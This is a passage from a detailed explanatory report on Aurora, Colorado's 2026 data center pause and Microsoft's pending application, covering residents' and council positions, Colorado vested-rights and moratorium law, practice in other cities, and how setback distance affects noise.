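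The setback could matter much more. The proposal before the council on 7 December would ban data centers close to residentially zoned land. If it applied to Microsoft's project, the company might have to move its building or even abandon the site. But Microsoft had applied more than a month earlier, and if the council follows the approach of the August resolution, the setback will cover only later applications.

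Wiles does not appear to expect the proposed setback to stop Microsoft. She told The Denver Focal that council members would like the company to "move a little bit further away from homes" and that she hoped for a compromise. If she thought the setback would apply to the project, she would see less need to persuade the company. Her remark is only indirect evidence, and the proposal's text may specify what happens to pending applications.

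Approving a first building under the old rules would not necessarily exempt later buildings on the same campus. As with the pause, the city could treat a later site plan as a new application and apply the setback. If Microsoft wants a campus, it would then have a reason to include as many buildings as possible in the current application, provided the city allows such a change during the review.

Aurora's existing noise limits apply to businesses while they operate. If the council writes the planned limits on vibration and low-frequency noise the same way, they could apply to Microsoft's data center once it opens, regardless of when Microsoft applied. If the council instead makes them design standards for site plans, Microsoft could argue that they came too late.

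The ban on tax incentives would not affect Microsoft's permission to build. Harford reports that council member Alison Coombs noted that the council can already vote on each sales or use tax incentive. A pending site plan therefore does not entitle Microsoft to an incentive, and the council could refuse one even without the ban. It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft has asked for an incentive or already has an agreement with the city. If it has done neither, the ban would raise the project's cost only if Microsoft had been counting on an incentive.

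## What residents, council members and companies argue

Most people quoted in news reports on the dispute accept that Aurora will have data centers. They disagree about where companies may build them, whether new rules must come first, and who bears the costs. Jeffrey McFarland, a resident, is an exception. "There are people like myself who are actively against this in its entirety," he said, citing the drought as a reason, in Denver7's *Aurora city council takes first steps toward data center regulations*.

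### Residents who want distance and plain information

On 23 November the residents' group Join Unite seemed to have won. Vantage had given up the 48th Avenue site, and the council passed the pause. The Denver Focal, rewriting a station's report, quoted Dan Bergander, a member of the group, as saying, "It took the stress off us." Another member, Tara Miller, said both pieces of news had excited the group. A few days later they learned that Microsoft had applied to build nearby.

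Bergander mainly wants a plain summary of what Microsoft intends to build, how it might expand, and whether the proposed building is the first of several. "We need a Reader's Digest version of their site plan," he said. A site plan may contain much of this, but few residents are used to reading technical drawings. Later buildings matter to neighbors because a campus could bring more noise, generators and construction than a single building. If neighbors learn of an expansion only when Microsoft applies for it, the first building will already be there.

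He also wants a "level of commitment from the zoning committee", presumably meaning the Planning and Zoning Commission. But the commission may never handle the application if the planning director decides on the site plan alone.

Tara Miller argues that the problem is too big for one city and that the state should regulate data centers instead. She said that the "patchwork approach" of regulating them "city by city, plot of land by plot of land" was not working. Her own group, for example, spent months fighting one company over one piece of land, then found that a second company was applying to build on another.

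Data center rules also differ between Aurora and neighboring Denver. Denver, which already has 50 data centers, has halted new ones until 21 May 2027, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026). Denver's halt was in force by August, when Aurora's council rejected a pause, so for about three months a developer who could not apply in Denver could still apply in Aurora. Denver's halt is due to end four months before Aurora's, and the two cities are writing their new rules separately. Denver planned a working group of utilities, unions, industry, advocacy groups and residents to recommend policies by May.

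State rules could also cover matters that Aurora cannot regulate. Denver7 reports that the city has no authority over data centers' effects on energy. Xcel and the Public Utilities Commission, the state's utility regulator, handle those. It is unclear what Tara Miller wants the state rules to contain, or whether they would replace local rules or set a minimum for them. Axios expects another fight over data centers in the state legislature in 2027.

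"Distance is what protects us," Gary Zimmerman told The Denver Focal. He agrees that data centers need measures to limit pollution, but says those are not enough, and that none of the neighbors want their children exposed to the exhaust or noise. The case for distance over other safeguards is that it doesn't depend on anyone maintaining equipment or enforcing limits. Aurora evaluates a site's noise only after someone complains, so residents who rely on noise limits have to put up with a problem before the city looks into it.

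Zimmerman uses artificial intelligence himself and does not oppose data centers as such, but he wants companies to build them far enough from homes and hospitals that they do not interfere with people's lives. He has not been quoted giving a specific distance.

Other residents have worried more about water and electricity than about living next to a data center. Arvin Martinez told Denver7 in August that a new data center would be "taking what little water we have". Martinez also feared higher electricity bills for people "who already have trouble paying their bills". Moving a project farther from homes but still within Aurora would not address either concern.

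Makenna Green took a milder view at the same meeting, saying that people learn more about data centers as companies build them. Green preferred "educated building" to a rush, which supports building slowly but not necessarily stopping.

### Council members who wanted rules before buildings

Amy Wiles described her August resolution as pro-community, not anti-business. She said it "should not be too much to ask" for data centers to be good partners to the community, according to Sentinel Colorado. She wanted the city "to get things right before we get too far down the road."

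Her resolution would have limited where companies could build data centers. It also called for setbacks, buffers, and special or conditional use permits to reduce the harm to neighborhoods. Sentinel Colorado reports that it "also" prohibited closed-loop cooling, but this should probably read evaporative cooling. The sentence comes just after a description of Gardner's ban on evaporative cooling, and a ban on closed-loop systems would have pushed operators toward using more water.

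The case for a pause, as opposed to new rules alone, is that it keeps companies from getting projects in under the old rules while the city writes new ones. Writing them takes weeks or months, and the old rules stay in force until the city finishes. If the new rules exempt projects already in the city's process, as Gardner's were to do, a company that dislikes the drafts has a reason to apply before the council adopts them. Its data center can then stand for decades under rules that the council had already decided to replace. Residents who spoke in August praised the proposed six-month moratorium, saying it would give the city time to find out which rules would best protect neighborhoods and resources.

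By December, Wiles was supporting a rule that would ban data centers within 750 feet of residentially zoned land. Between 750 feet and half a mile, they would be a conditional use, which requires a public hearing. Wiles called the proposal "a good compromise" that would separate data centers from neighborhoods.

She also explained why the distance should be measured from residentially zoned land as well as from existing homes. Much of eastern Aurora is still empty. If only existing homes counted, a company could build a data center beside a vacant residential lot, and families who later moved into houses there would live closer to it than the rule was meant to allow. Wiles said that counting zoned land would protect businesses as well as "our future homeowners". She may have meant that a company would be less likely to face complaints from people who arrived after it did.

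Wiles wants a compromise with Microsoft too, because it "feels like history is repeating itself". Microsoft is free to refuse one.

Mayor Coffman took a more confrontational position in October. Harford reported that he was ready to stop Trident despite the legal risk, which implies that he thought keeping the data center away from the surrounding neighborhoods was worth a lawsuit. Neighbors have to live with a finished data center for as long as it operates, whereas a city can move on after settling or losing a lawsuit.

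Later that month Vantage asked the city to wait. Harford's article includes a reply that opposed any delay. It was probably Coffman's, since it matches his position and the article's picture appears to come from his Facebook page. The reply describes a single plan in which the pause would stop new applications while the council wrote the rules, and the rules would prevent another dispute like Trident after the pause ended.

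### Council members who wanted rules without a pause

Curtis Gardner agreed in August that Aurora needed new rules for data centers, but he did not agree that the city had to stop taking applications while it wrote them. He wanted "appropriate safeguards, both for residents and businesses that operate within the city".

Gardner's resolution targeted particular harms through a cooling ban and setbacks. If the concern is that data centers can use too much water and stand too close to homes, the council can address both problems directly. But a pause stops a well-designed project in an industrial district along with a badly placed one. Aurora also already had rules on water, noise and location that it could build on.

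Other opponents of Wiles's resolution said they did not want to drive business away and that data centers contribute significantly to the city's revenue. City manager Jason Batchelor put that revenue at more than $24 million, though Sentinel Colorado does not give the period. Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson voted against the resolution, but the article attributes these arguments only to "some council members" and does not identify who made which.

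The worry about driving business away extends beyond the projects a pause would stop. A company choosing between cities has to commit money to land, design and grid connections long before it can open. An indefinite pause gives it no date to plan around, and a council that has paused one industry might later pause another. Gardner's resolution offered more certainty because it set a short deadline and exempted projects already in the city's process.

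The ban on tax incentives, which advanced in November, offered council members another way to act against data centers without stopping applications. But according to Harford, Alison Coombs said the council can already vote on each incentive, which suggests Coombs thought the ban would add little.

### What Vantage and Xcel say

In October, Vantage asked the council to delay both a moratorium and new rules. The best argument for the delay is that Vantage was looking for another site, as residents had wanted. A moratorium could have left it with nowhere else in Aurora to apply and given it more reason to fight for the 48th Avenue site. New rules on distance could have ruled out an alternative site just as Vantage was about to choose it.

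Mark Freeman said in early November that there was no decision to relocate. Freeman was probably speaking for Vantage, though Freeman's role is unconfirmed. Neither Freeman, in that remark, nor Vantage, in the 23 November announcement reported by Voltgrid News, is known to have defended the original location.

Xcel Energy disputes the complaint that data centers raise electricity bills. "Data centers do not raise your (electricity) rates," Nathan Steele of Xcel said in *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations* (Harford, 2026). "Data centers pay their own way." Hollie Velasquez Horvath, also of Xcel, has likewise said that data centers pay for the grid equipment they need. If those payments cover all the extra costs, other customers do not have to pay for any of them through their bills.

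Andrew Holder, who directs Xcel's relations with communities and local governments in Colorado, was more conciliatory in August. He told Denver7 that the company was "really just listening" and supporting its local government and economic development partners. He said Xcel wanted to hear people's concerns so that it could address them when it took part in such projects.

### Microsoft's general commitments

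Microsoft has made no known public statement on the Aurora project. It has made promises about data centers in particular places elsewhere and about all its new projects, but none of these promises mentions Aurora.

When Microsoft announced its expansion in Cheyenne, Wyoming, it said that it would minimize its water use and replenish more water than it used, including through projects in the Colorado River basin. It also said that it matches electricity from fossil fuels one for one with carbon-free energy that it buys. Even with this matching, the local grid may still supply a data center with electricity from fossil fuels at times.

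The company's existing data centers in Wyoming use evaporative cooling for less than 10 percent of the year. Some of its newest designs need no regular supply of water for cooling once the system is full. Aurora's September ban would presumably rule out the older design, even though it evaporates water for only a small part of the year.

Microsoft's *Cheyenne datacenter expansion update* also argues for data centers in general, on the grounds that phones, online classes and games depend on them, as do local hospitals, schools and governments. Microsoft held an information session for Cheyenne residents at a community college on 28 May 2026. A similar session could meet Bergander's request for a plain summary, though no report mentions one in Aurora.

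Rich Miller (2026) reports in *Microsoft Wants Data Centers to Blend In to Their Settings* that Microsoft promised in September 2026 to use "nature-inspired" designs at all new projects in the United States and at more than 20 existing sites there and in Germany. The company plans to combine ecological research with community comments, then design the land, water and restoration work to follow how the local environment functions. It first tried the approach in 2022 at a campus in the Netherlands, where it planted 150 native trees and 2,300 square meters of shrubs, grasses and ground cover.

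| Commitment | Where it applies | Does it cover Aurora? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-loop cooling | New Microsoft data centers | Yes, as a company-wide plan |
| Replenishing more water than it uses | Announced for Cheyenne | Not by itself |
| Matching fossil-fuel electricity with carbon-free energy | Announced for Cheyenne, apparently describing all of the company's operations | Probably |
| Nature-inspired site design | All new projects in the United States | Yes, if Microsoft builds there |
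| Information session for residents | Cheyenne, May 2026 | No |

A company can revise plans like these, and Aurora can enforce them only if they become part of an approval or an agreement with the city. Native trees may hide a building from the street, but the plans do little to address Zimmerman's main concern, which is how close the building would be to homes.

### Where the positions conflict

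The parties disagree on three points. The first is whether the city should protect applications that companies have already filed. Gardner's resolution would have protected them, and so does the pause. The argument for protecting them is that it would be unfair for a company that designed a project to meet the published rules to lose its investment because the council changed them halfway through. The neighbors would face the same noise and exhaust regardless of when the company applied. In October Coffman was willing to risk a lawsuit to stop a project that the city was already reviewing, while Wiles now hopes to persuade Microsoft to move.

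They also disagree about how much distance is enough. Gardner and Wiles both proposed setbacks in August, so the dispute is over their size, where they should apply and whether to measure them from homes or from residentially zoned land. Wiles accepts 750 feet as a minimum, with public hearings for projects within half a mile. Zimmerman wants data centers far enough away that people nearby do not notice them, which could mean more or less than 750 feet depending on the site. McFarland opposes data centers anywhere in the city, whatever the setback.

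The third disagreement is over whether the benefits of data centers outweigh their demands on water and power. Council members who opposed a pause stressed the revenue, which helps pay for services across Aurora, while residents such as Martinez were concerned about the water supply and their household bills. Steele said that data centers pay their own way, which, if correct, addresses the concern about electricity rates but not the one about water.

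## Whether the pause could have stopped applications already filed

The council probably could not have stopped Microsoft's application on 23 November, even without the exemption for applications the city had already accepted. In Colorado, a city decides an application under the rules in force when the developer filed it, and Microsoft filed before the pause existed. An exception for public health and safety might have allowed the council to act, but the case for using it was weak. The council was much freer to act in August, before Microsoft applied.

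### How Colorado law protects a project

Under common law, which courts develop through their rulings, landowners can finish a project despite new rules if they have already taken substantial steps toward it. The legislature added a vested property rights law in 1987 and overhauled it in 1999. *Changes to Colorado's Vested Property Rights Law* (Levy, 1999) describes the overhaul as a compromise between homebuilders and local governments. The law gives a project some protection once the developer applies, and more once the city approves it.

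*Colorado Revised Statutes § 24-68-102.5* (FindLaw, 2025) protects applications already filed. When a developer applies for approval of a "site specific development plan," only the laws in effect at that time govern the application and the city's decision. Those laws include the general zoning and any rules the city has adopted for the particular parcel.

A landowner obtains a vested right later, when the city approves the plan, with or without conditions, after notice and a public hearing, according to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-103*. Zoning that allows a use does not create a vested right by itself. Once the right exists, the city cannot impose a moratorium on the project or otherwise delay it, with exceptions such as the owner's consent or the discovery of a hazard that nobody could reasonably have found earlier, according to Justia's *Colorado Revised Statutes § 24-68-105* (2016).

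There is no report that the city had approved Microsoft's plans by 23 November, so the company probably had only the protection for filed applications. Section 24-68-102.5 does not mention moratoriums, so the city could have argued that a pause delays a decision but leaves the old rules in place. Microsoft could have replied that if "only" the earlier laws govern an application, a later pause cannot apply to it. Microsoft's reading fits the wording better, though a court might have to settle the point. A delay would have done little for the neighbors anyway, because the city would still have had to judge the project by the old rules when the pause ended.

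The law covers Aurora even though it is a home-rule city, meaning one that governs itself under its own charter. Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-102* defines "local government" to include home-rule cities.

Microsoft's site plan also appears to qualify as a site specific development plan, which describes "with reasonable certainty" the type and intensity of use on a particular parcel. A drawing of a data center's buildings and equipment does that. A subdivision plat can qualify too, but one that shows only lot boundaries may reveal too little about how the lots will be used. Sketch plans, utility filings and final construction drawings do not qualify, so asking Xcel for a grid connection does not protect a developer from later rule changes.

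Each city decides which of its approvals create a vested right. Aurora's choice is unconfirmed, and it could matter for Microsoft because the planning director can approve a site plan without a public hearing. If Microsoft's plan was approved that way, the company might not have a vested right under the statute, and the city could try to impose new rules before construction started. Microsoft might therefore want a hearing as much as the residents do. A formal vested right would help residents in one way, because the deadline for challenging the approval in court would not start until a newspaper published notice of it.

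Microsoft could claim a vested right under common law even if it has none under the statute. The legislature kept that option open, as Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-106* shows. A company that has only bought land and paid for plans would probably have a weaker claim than one that has started building.

### Which of Microsoft's dates counts

A city must review an application under the rules in force when it was submitted, even if the review starts later. For this to apply, the application must be "substantially complete" and meet the city's filing requirements. If a city reviews projects in several stages, the rules in force when the original first-stage application was submitted apply to all of them.

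October is therefore the right date if Microsoft's first version was substantially complete. The 20 November revision would not have reset the date unless it changed the project so much that the city could treat it as a new application. The statutory definition does not address revisions.

| Date that fixes the rules | When this date would apply | Could the 23 November pause cover Microsoft? | Could a pause passed on 9 November have covered it? |
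| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October (first filing) | The first version was substantially complete | No | No |
| 20 November (revision) | Only the revised version was substantially complete | No | Yes |
| 23 November (start of review) | A court treated the start of review as submission, which is unlikely | No, because the vote came later that day | Yes |
| After 23 November | The revised version still lacked essential parts | Yes, but the city's own exemption might protect it | Yes |

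The pause that the council passed has the same result under all three reported dates. The date would have mattered if one of the earlier attempts had succeeded. A pause on 9 November could have covered Microsoft if its October filing was badly incomplete. A pause on 26 October could also have covered it if the company filed in the last days of the month.

The 10 August vote mattered more for Microsoft than any of these. Wiles's resolution would have paused new applications two months before the company filed, so the city could have refused Microsoft's application without changing the rules for a pending one. Applying a new pause to Trident in October would have exposed the city to the lawsuit Coffman said he was willing to risk, because Vantage's application was already pending.

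The rule about stages could make the date even earlier. If the Fulenwider master plan covers Microsoft's land, the company could argue that the application for that plan was the first stage. If a court agreed, the September ban on evaporative cooling might not apply, and later buildings on the land might be protected too. The city could answer that a master plan for a large area does not describe a data center with reasonable certainty.

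The city's exemption protects applications the city has "accepted," which is a slightly different test from the statute's. A developer who submitted a substantially complete application before the pause could claim the state's protection even if city staff had not yet accepted it. Conversely, the city's exemption may cover an incomplete application that state law would not protect.

### The exception for public health and safety

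A city may apply a new law to pending applications if the law is "necessary for the immediate preservation of public health and safety." The council would probably have needed this exception to stop Microsoft or Trident with a new rule.

Neighbors could point to diesel exhaust and noise. They could also argue that the city has to act before construction, since it cannot easily move a finished data center. But the exhaust and noise would be hard to call "immediate," because Microsoft still needs several approvals and its generators cannot affect anyone until the company has built the site.

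The council's other decisions would also make an emergency hard to prove. The pause leaves Aurora's existing data centers alone and allows new ones in the northeastern corner of the city. A judge might ask why a data center is an urgent danger on one side of Powhaton Road but not on the other.

A rule narrower than a pause on all data centers would be easier to defend. If measurements showed that generator exhaust reached unsafe levels at a certain distance, for example, the council could limit generators within that distance of homes and apply the limit to pending projects. A pause would also cover projects that posed no such danger.

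### What the courts allow

The leading Colorado case on moratoriums involved one almost exactly as long as Aurora's. In March 2003 Pitkin County, which includes Aspen, stopped processing most land use applications in two valleys while it prepared a master plan that state law required. The county expected to need 60 days but extended the halt to about ten months. The Droste family, who owned about 925 acres there, sued.

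In *Droste v. Board of County Commissioners of the County of Pitkin* (2007), the family argued that Colorado law allowed a county to impose a moratorium only while adopting a zoning plan, and for at most six months. A majority of the Colorado Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a 1974 law giving local governments broad powers over land use implied a power to impose a reasonable moratorium through a public hearing process. The six-month limit applied to moratoriums adopted without a hearing.

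Justice Eid, joined by Justice Coats, objected in dissent that Pitkin's ordinance had no end date, so the county could have kept the moratorium going for 20 or 30 months. Eid also noted that the hearing took place nearly a month after the moratorium began. The first objection doesn't apply to Aurora's pause, which has an end date. The indefinite moratorium that Coffman wanted in October would have been more like Pitkin's.

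*Droste* gives Aurora good support for pausing new applications for ten months. The six-month limit applies to county commissioners, not city councils. A developer could still point out that Pitkin was preparing a plan the state had ordered, while Aurora chose to rewrite its own rules. It is also unconfirmed whether Aurora's council held a formal public hearing on the pause.

But the Drostes had not filed for any of the three possible projects they discussed with the county in February 2003, so the court did not have to decide whether a moratorium could stop an application already under review. They also did not claim compensation.

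The US Constitution requires governments to pay for property they take, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court upheld a 32-month moratorium on development around Lake Tahoe. Doering (2026) wrote *Constitutional limits on moratoria* for the Colorado Municipal League, an association of the state's cities and towns. Doering explains that courts weigh the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor and the character of the government's action. Length is only one factor, though the court suggested that moratoriums of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism."

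In a 2016 case between Fort Collins and the oil and gas industry, the Colorado Supreme Court treated five years as too long for a true "temporary time-out." Aurora's pause is short by that standard, but an extension past November 2027 would take it beyond a year and make it somewhat harder to defend.

A developer would struggle to win much money over a ten-month pause. Colorado's Court of Appeals has held that changes in land value during a temporary moratorium are part of owning land, unless the delay is extraordinary. Courts are also likely to treat the hope of getting a permit as too speculative to compensate. If Aurora had wrongly stopped Microsoft's application, a court would more likely have ordered the city to resume its review under the old rules.

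Doering explains that a city cannot suspend an ordinance by passing a resolution, which involves fewer formalities. Aurora's zoning table is part of an ordinance, but Denver7 described Wiles's August measure as an emergency resolution. If the measure was meant to suspend the zoning by itself, a developer such as Microsoft might have been able to have it overturned in court.

### How other places treated pending projects

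Denver protected fewer projects than Aurora did. Its one-year pause began on 21 May 2026 and stopped the city from accepting, processing or approving zoning permits and site plans for data centers. It did not affect projects that already had permits (Oladimeji, 2026, *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers*), and it covers data centers only where they would be the main use of a site (The Gazette, 2026). Denver's terms would have stopped an application like Microsoft's, which the company had filed but Aurora had not approved.

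The Denver dispute centered on a campus that CoreSite planned to build in three phases in the Elyria-Swansea neighborhood. The city had approved the first phase, a 180,000-square-foot building, under an industrial category for "wholesale trade or storage," according to Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026). City leaders told Denver7 that the pause would not apply to that building because it already had approvals and construction had progressed. Still, several council members regretted having allowed it, and council president Amanda Sandoval told the neighbors it was "a misstep."

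Bhakta (2026) reported in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers* that CoreSite's other two buildings have to wait. In March, a spokesperson for Denver's planning department had told Axios that a moratorium would not stop later phases, but that they would have to follow any new rules. Both accounts may describe a policy that lets CoreSite build the later phases only after Denver finishes its rules.

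It is unclear whether CoreSite had applied for the later buildings before the pause. If it had, it could argue that section 24-68-102.5 entitles it to review under the old rules. Otherwise, Denver could make it wait.

Larimer County did not have to decide what to do about pending projects. When it paused applications in January 2026, no developer had applied to build a data center on a specific site in the area it regulates, according to Larimer County's *Data Center Regulations*. The county has extended the pause twice, most recently to 25 February 2027, making it about 13 months in all. Logan County, in northeastern Colorado, also acted early, after discussing a possible data center of about two gigawatts. Permanent rules replaced its 180-day moratorium after about four months, according to the inventory *Colorado Moratoria* (2026).

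Aurora, Illinois, tried to avoid an all-or-nothing choice. In September 2025 its council voted 10 to 1 to pause new data centers and warehouses for 180 days, with an exemption for completed applications that developers had already filed, The Voice's *Aurora City Council approves six-month data center moratorium* reported. Other developers had two options, which the City of Aurora's *Data Center and Warehouse Moratorium* describes:

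- **Conditional processing:** developers could apply during the pause at their own risk. The city would give final approval only after the pause ended, and only if the project met the new rules.
- **Hardship appeal:** developers who were already preparing an application could ask to proceed under the old rules if they showed that waiting would cause hardship.

Citizen Portal, which summarizes public meetings, reported that the council approved several hardship appeals. According to the City of Aurora's *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers* (2026), the council approved new rules on 24 March 2026, one day after the 180-day pause was due to end, and the city had invoked a single 30-day extension in case members needed more time.

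Conditional processing would be riskier in Colorado. If Aurora accepted an application during its pause, the developer could claim that the zoning in force when it applied governed the project even after the council adopted new rules. The city could try to prevent this by writing into the pause that future rules would apply. Refusing new applications is simpler, which gives the city a strong reason to read the pause as barring them.

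A hardship appeal would fit Colorado law more easily. It would help a developer who had spent heavily on plans but missed the filing date. Neither section 24-68-102.5 nor Aurora's exemption protects such a developer. No report mentions a hardship appeal in Aurora's pause.

### What the law required and what the council chose

| Feature of the pause | Did state law require it? |
| --- | --- |
| Old rules for substantially complete applications filed earlier | Probably, unless the health and safety exception applied |
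| Exemption for incomplete applications the city had accepted | No |
| New data centers still allowed in the northeastern corner | No |
| Start in November instead of August | No |
| End date of 30 September 2027 | No, though a court would consider the length |
| No reported hardship appeal | No |

Aurora city staff drafted a similar exemption for projects already under way in 2019. *A moratorium of oil and gas permitting* (City of Aurora, 2019) proposed a six-month pause on oil and gas permits but exempted wells whose operators were already seeking permits under an agreement with the city. The draft leaves the dates of passage blank, and it is unconfirmed whether the council adopted it. Still, the data center exemption may reflect the city's usual drafting as much as any special concern for Microsoft.

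### Whether the exemption invited a rush to file

An exemption for earlier applications gives developers a reason to file before a pause begins. The Colorado Supreme Court recognized the broader problem in *Droste*, citing *Tahoe-Sierra* for the point that moratoriums counter landowners' incentive to develop quickly before new rules arrive. Aurora's council debated a pause in public for 15 weeks before passing one, which gave developers plenty of warning.

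Microsoft applied in October, the month Coffman began calling for a moratorium, but it probably started work on the plans well before then, because plans for a building of 385,000 square feet take time to prepare. It also filed plans for its campus in Georgia that month, so the Aurora application may have been part of a wider building program rather than a response to his call.

There is little sign that the warning led to a wider rush to file. The Denver Focal describes only one application as getting in just before the pause, and a rush might have produced more over those 15 weeks. Only the city's list of accepted applications could rule out a wider rush.

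A city can prevent a rush of new applications without stopping pending ones by starting the pause before the public hearing. Pitkin County's moratorium took effect on 12 March 2003, four weeks before its hearing. Larimer County first adopted a 30-day pause, then held a hearing within two weeks and extended it. Developers in both places had less time to react than those in Aurora. But residents and landowners get a formal hearing only after the pause has begun, which was one of Eid's objections in *Droste*.

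Without protection for filed applications, a council could wait to see a project, then write a rule to block it. This would hurt builders of homes and shops as well as Microsoft, which helps explain why homebuilders had a stake in the 1999 law.

Microsoft has a weaker case for protection than a developer who applied before August. By October the company could have known that Aurora might change its rules. Doering notes that courts consider such warnings when an owner claims compensation, because they affect what an investor could reasonably expect. But section 24-68-102.5 has no exception for developers who expected new rules, so the warning would not have helped the city refuse to review the application.

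If the council had stopped Trident or Microsoft anyway, it might have gained time to bargain over another site, even if it eventually lost in court. But that would have been an expensive way to get a company to negotiate, and the council would have knowingly risked breaking state law. Stopping Trident proved unnecessary because Vantage gave up the site.

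## How far data centers should stand from homes

State law protects applications that developers have already filed, but the council can still set minimum distances from homes for later ones. At a town hall in June, before the pause, Amy Wiles said she had considered a moratorium but now preferred targeted rules, including "a neighborhood buffer" to keep data centers from being built right next to houses, Sentinel Colorado reported.

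### From a buffer to 750 feet

Curtis Gardner's resolution of 10 August called for setbacks and landscape buffers in certain areas, but Sentinel Colorado's report on the vote gives no setback distance.

Two weeks later the council discussed the staff's first ideas at a study session, where members don't take final votes. Members asked for smaller buffer zones and possible size categories for data centers, according to Govly's *Study Session of the Aurora City Council, August 24, 2026* (2026). That summary is short and probably automated, so it is weak evidence. But Denver7 also reported a disagreement over whether standards should vary by size, in which Mayor Coffman said, "I fail to see why we wouldn't want different standards for different sizes". Gianina Horton wanted the city to look more closely at noise, even if that was costly.

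Wiles told The Center Square that she strongly supported larger setbacks from neighborhoods but did not believe they would happen, given how the majority was voting. She also argued that Aurora has so much industrial and warehouse land that nobody needs to build a data center beside a neighborhood.

On 14 September the council banned evaporative cooling at future data centers but could not agree on setbacks, the minimum distances from homes, Sentinel Colorado reported the next day. How members voted and which distances they debated are unconfirmed. City manager Jason Batchelor had expected a final vote on the rules by early October, but the setback was back on the agenda on 7 December, with the pause still in force.

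| Distance from residentially zoned land | Under the 7 December proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 750 feet | No data centers |
| 750 feet to half a mile (2,640 feet) | Conditional use, with a public hearing |
| More than half a mile | Apparently the existing zoning rules |

The outcome of the 7 December meeting is unconfirmed. The point on the data center's side from which the city would measure is also unconfirmed. It could be the property line, the building's wall or the nearest outdoor equipment.

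The city's choice of where to measure from could decide whether a site is usable. A square lot of 108 acres, the size of the Trident site, is about 2,170 feet on each side. If homes border one side, the setback rules out about a third of the lot when measured from the building, leaving about 71 acres, and the whole lot when measured from the property line. Every part of the lot is within half a mile of the homes, so a data center there would also need a hearing.

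### Why the rule counts empty land

Zoning shows where houses may go before anyone builds them, so counting land zoned for houses protects the future homeowners Wiles had in mind. It also gives a data center developer a fixed boundary to design around, whereas the nearest existing house can change from month to month in a part of the city where houses are still going up.

Some homes in Aurora are on land that is not zoned residential. The Mixed-Use Airport district, for example, can include housing, and a rule that measured distance only from residential districts would not protect homes there. The ordinance could protect them by also measuring from any land where a master plan allows housing.

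The council could also later rezone a field beside a data center for houses. The families who moved in would then live less than 750 feet from it, despite the setback. Preventing that would take a second rule to keep new housing away from existing data centers.

A setback measured only from residentially zoned land also doesn't cover schools and hospitals in other districts. In February 2026, city staff in Aurora, Illinois, proposed separation distances from residential, educational and hospital uses.

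### Noise limits, current and proposed

Aurora holds data centers to the same noise limits as other businesses, but the decibel figures are unconfirmed. Local noise rules usually use A-weighted decibels, which count low-pitched sound much less than high-pitched sound. Whether Aurora uses them is also unconfirmed.

During the pause, the council may add limits on vibration and low-frequency noise. The Denver Focal gives no figures for these limits, and the council may not have drafted them yet.

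The rules in Aurora, Illinois, suggest what such standards could contain. Wiles has cited that city as a model, and Axios describes its rules as strict. The city's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* lists daytime and nighttime noise limits and a vibration limit. Each developer must also submit a sound study and plan, with verification before the city issues the final occupancy permit. The Real Deal's *Aurora passes stringent rules on data center developments* (2026) reports that the rules also include baseline sound studies and standards for low-frequency noise.

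A baseline study records how loud a place is before construction. Without one, an operator can blame a later hum on the highway, and neighbors can't prove otherwise. Checking the noise before the building is occupied matters even more, because the operator still needs the city's permission to open. Aurora checks noise only after someone complains.

### What distance does to sound

Fans and chillers make most of the noise at a data center on a normal day. They run around the clock because the servers do, and neighbors may notice them most at night, when there is less traffic. Aurora's ban on evaporative cooling could make the noise somewhat worse, since many systems that save water release heat through large banks of outdoor fans.

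Sound from a small source spreads out in all directions and weakens as it goes. If d1 is the nearer distance and d2 the farther one, the level falls by 20 log10(d2/d1) decibels. For the two distances in the proposal:

20 × log10(2,640 / 750) = 20 × log10(3.52) ≈ 10.9 decibels

Data center noise of 50 decibels at 750 feet would fall to about 39 decibels at half a mile. The sound would have about one-twelfth of the energy, but people generally hear a 10-decibel drop as about half as loud.

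A long row of fans is not a small source. Someone standing near the middle of the row hears the far ends as well as the closest fans, and stepping back weakens the far ends less. For an even row of length L, the sound energy at a distance d straight out from the middle is proportional to arctan(L/2d) divided by d. The drop between the two distances then depends on how long the row is:

| Source of the noise | Drop from 750 to 2,640 feet |
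| --- | --- |
| Small source | 10.9 decibels |
| Row 1,000 feet long | 10.4 decibels |
| Row 3,000 feet long | 8.8 decibels |
| Endless row (the theoretical limit) | 5.5 decibels |

The simple formula is close enough for a single building, but it overstates the benefit of distance more for a campus whose buildings stretch over half a mile.

The first few hundred feet of distance reduce noise the most. Moving from 100 feet to 750 feet away lowers the noise of a small source by 17.5 decibels, and that of a 1,000-foot row by about 12.4. Moving another 1,890 feet, out to half a mile, lowers it by less in both cases. The best technical argument for a setback of several hundred feet is that it removes the worst exposures while using a modest amount of land.

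The calculation leaves out the ground, walls and weather. Soft ground and buildings in the way usually reduce the noise further. But on clear, still nights, a layer of warm air above cooler air can bend sound back toward the ground, so the noise at distant homes may be louder than calculated.

A setback is also the same for a small data center and a huge one, although their noise differs. Four identical buildings at the same distance produce 6 decibels more than one. The distance would have to double, from 750 feet to 1,500, to keep the noise at a house unchanged. Physics therefore supports Coffman's case for different standards by size, at least for noise. A proposal from the City of Tucson, Arizona, would apply its special rules only to data centers that exceed 25,000 square feet or 20 megawatts.

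The position of the equipment can matter nearly as much as the project's distance from homes. Placing the chillers on the far side of a 600-foot-deep building puts them 1,350 feet from the homes instead of 750. The added distance lowers their noise by about 5 decibels, almost half the reduction from moving the whole project to half a mile from the homes. The building also blocks some of the remaining sound.

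### The hum that a noise limit can miss

People near the CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, have objected to its constant, low-frequency noise as well as its decibel level, the Daily Herald reports. "You cannot only hear it, but you can feel it," one of them told the city council, according to CBS News' *Aurora City Council to possibly place strict regulations on new data centers*. Another described having to walk over to the fence or yell to talk with a neighbor.

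An A-weighted meter reading can understate such a hum. The weighting imitates human hearing, which is less sensitive to low pitches when sounds are quiet. The meter subtracts nothing at 1,000 hertz, which is in the upper range of a singing voice, but it subtracts about 16 decibels at 125 hertz and about 26 at 63 hertz, a deep hum.

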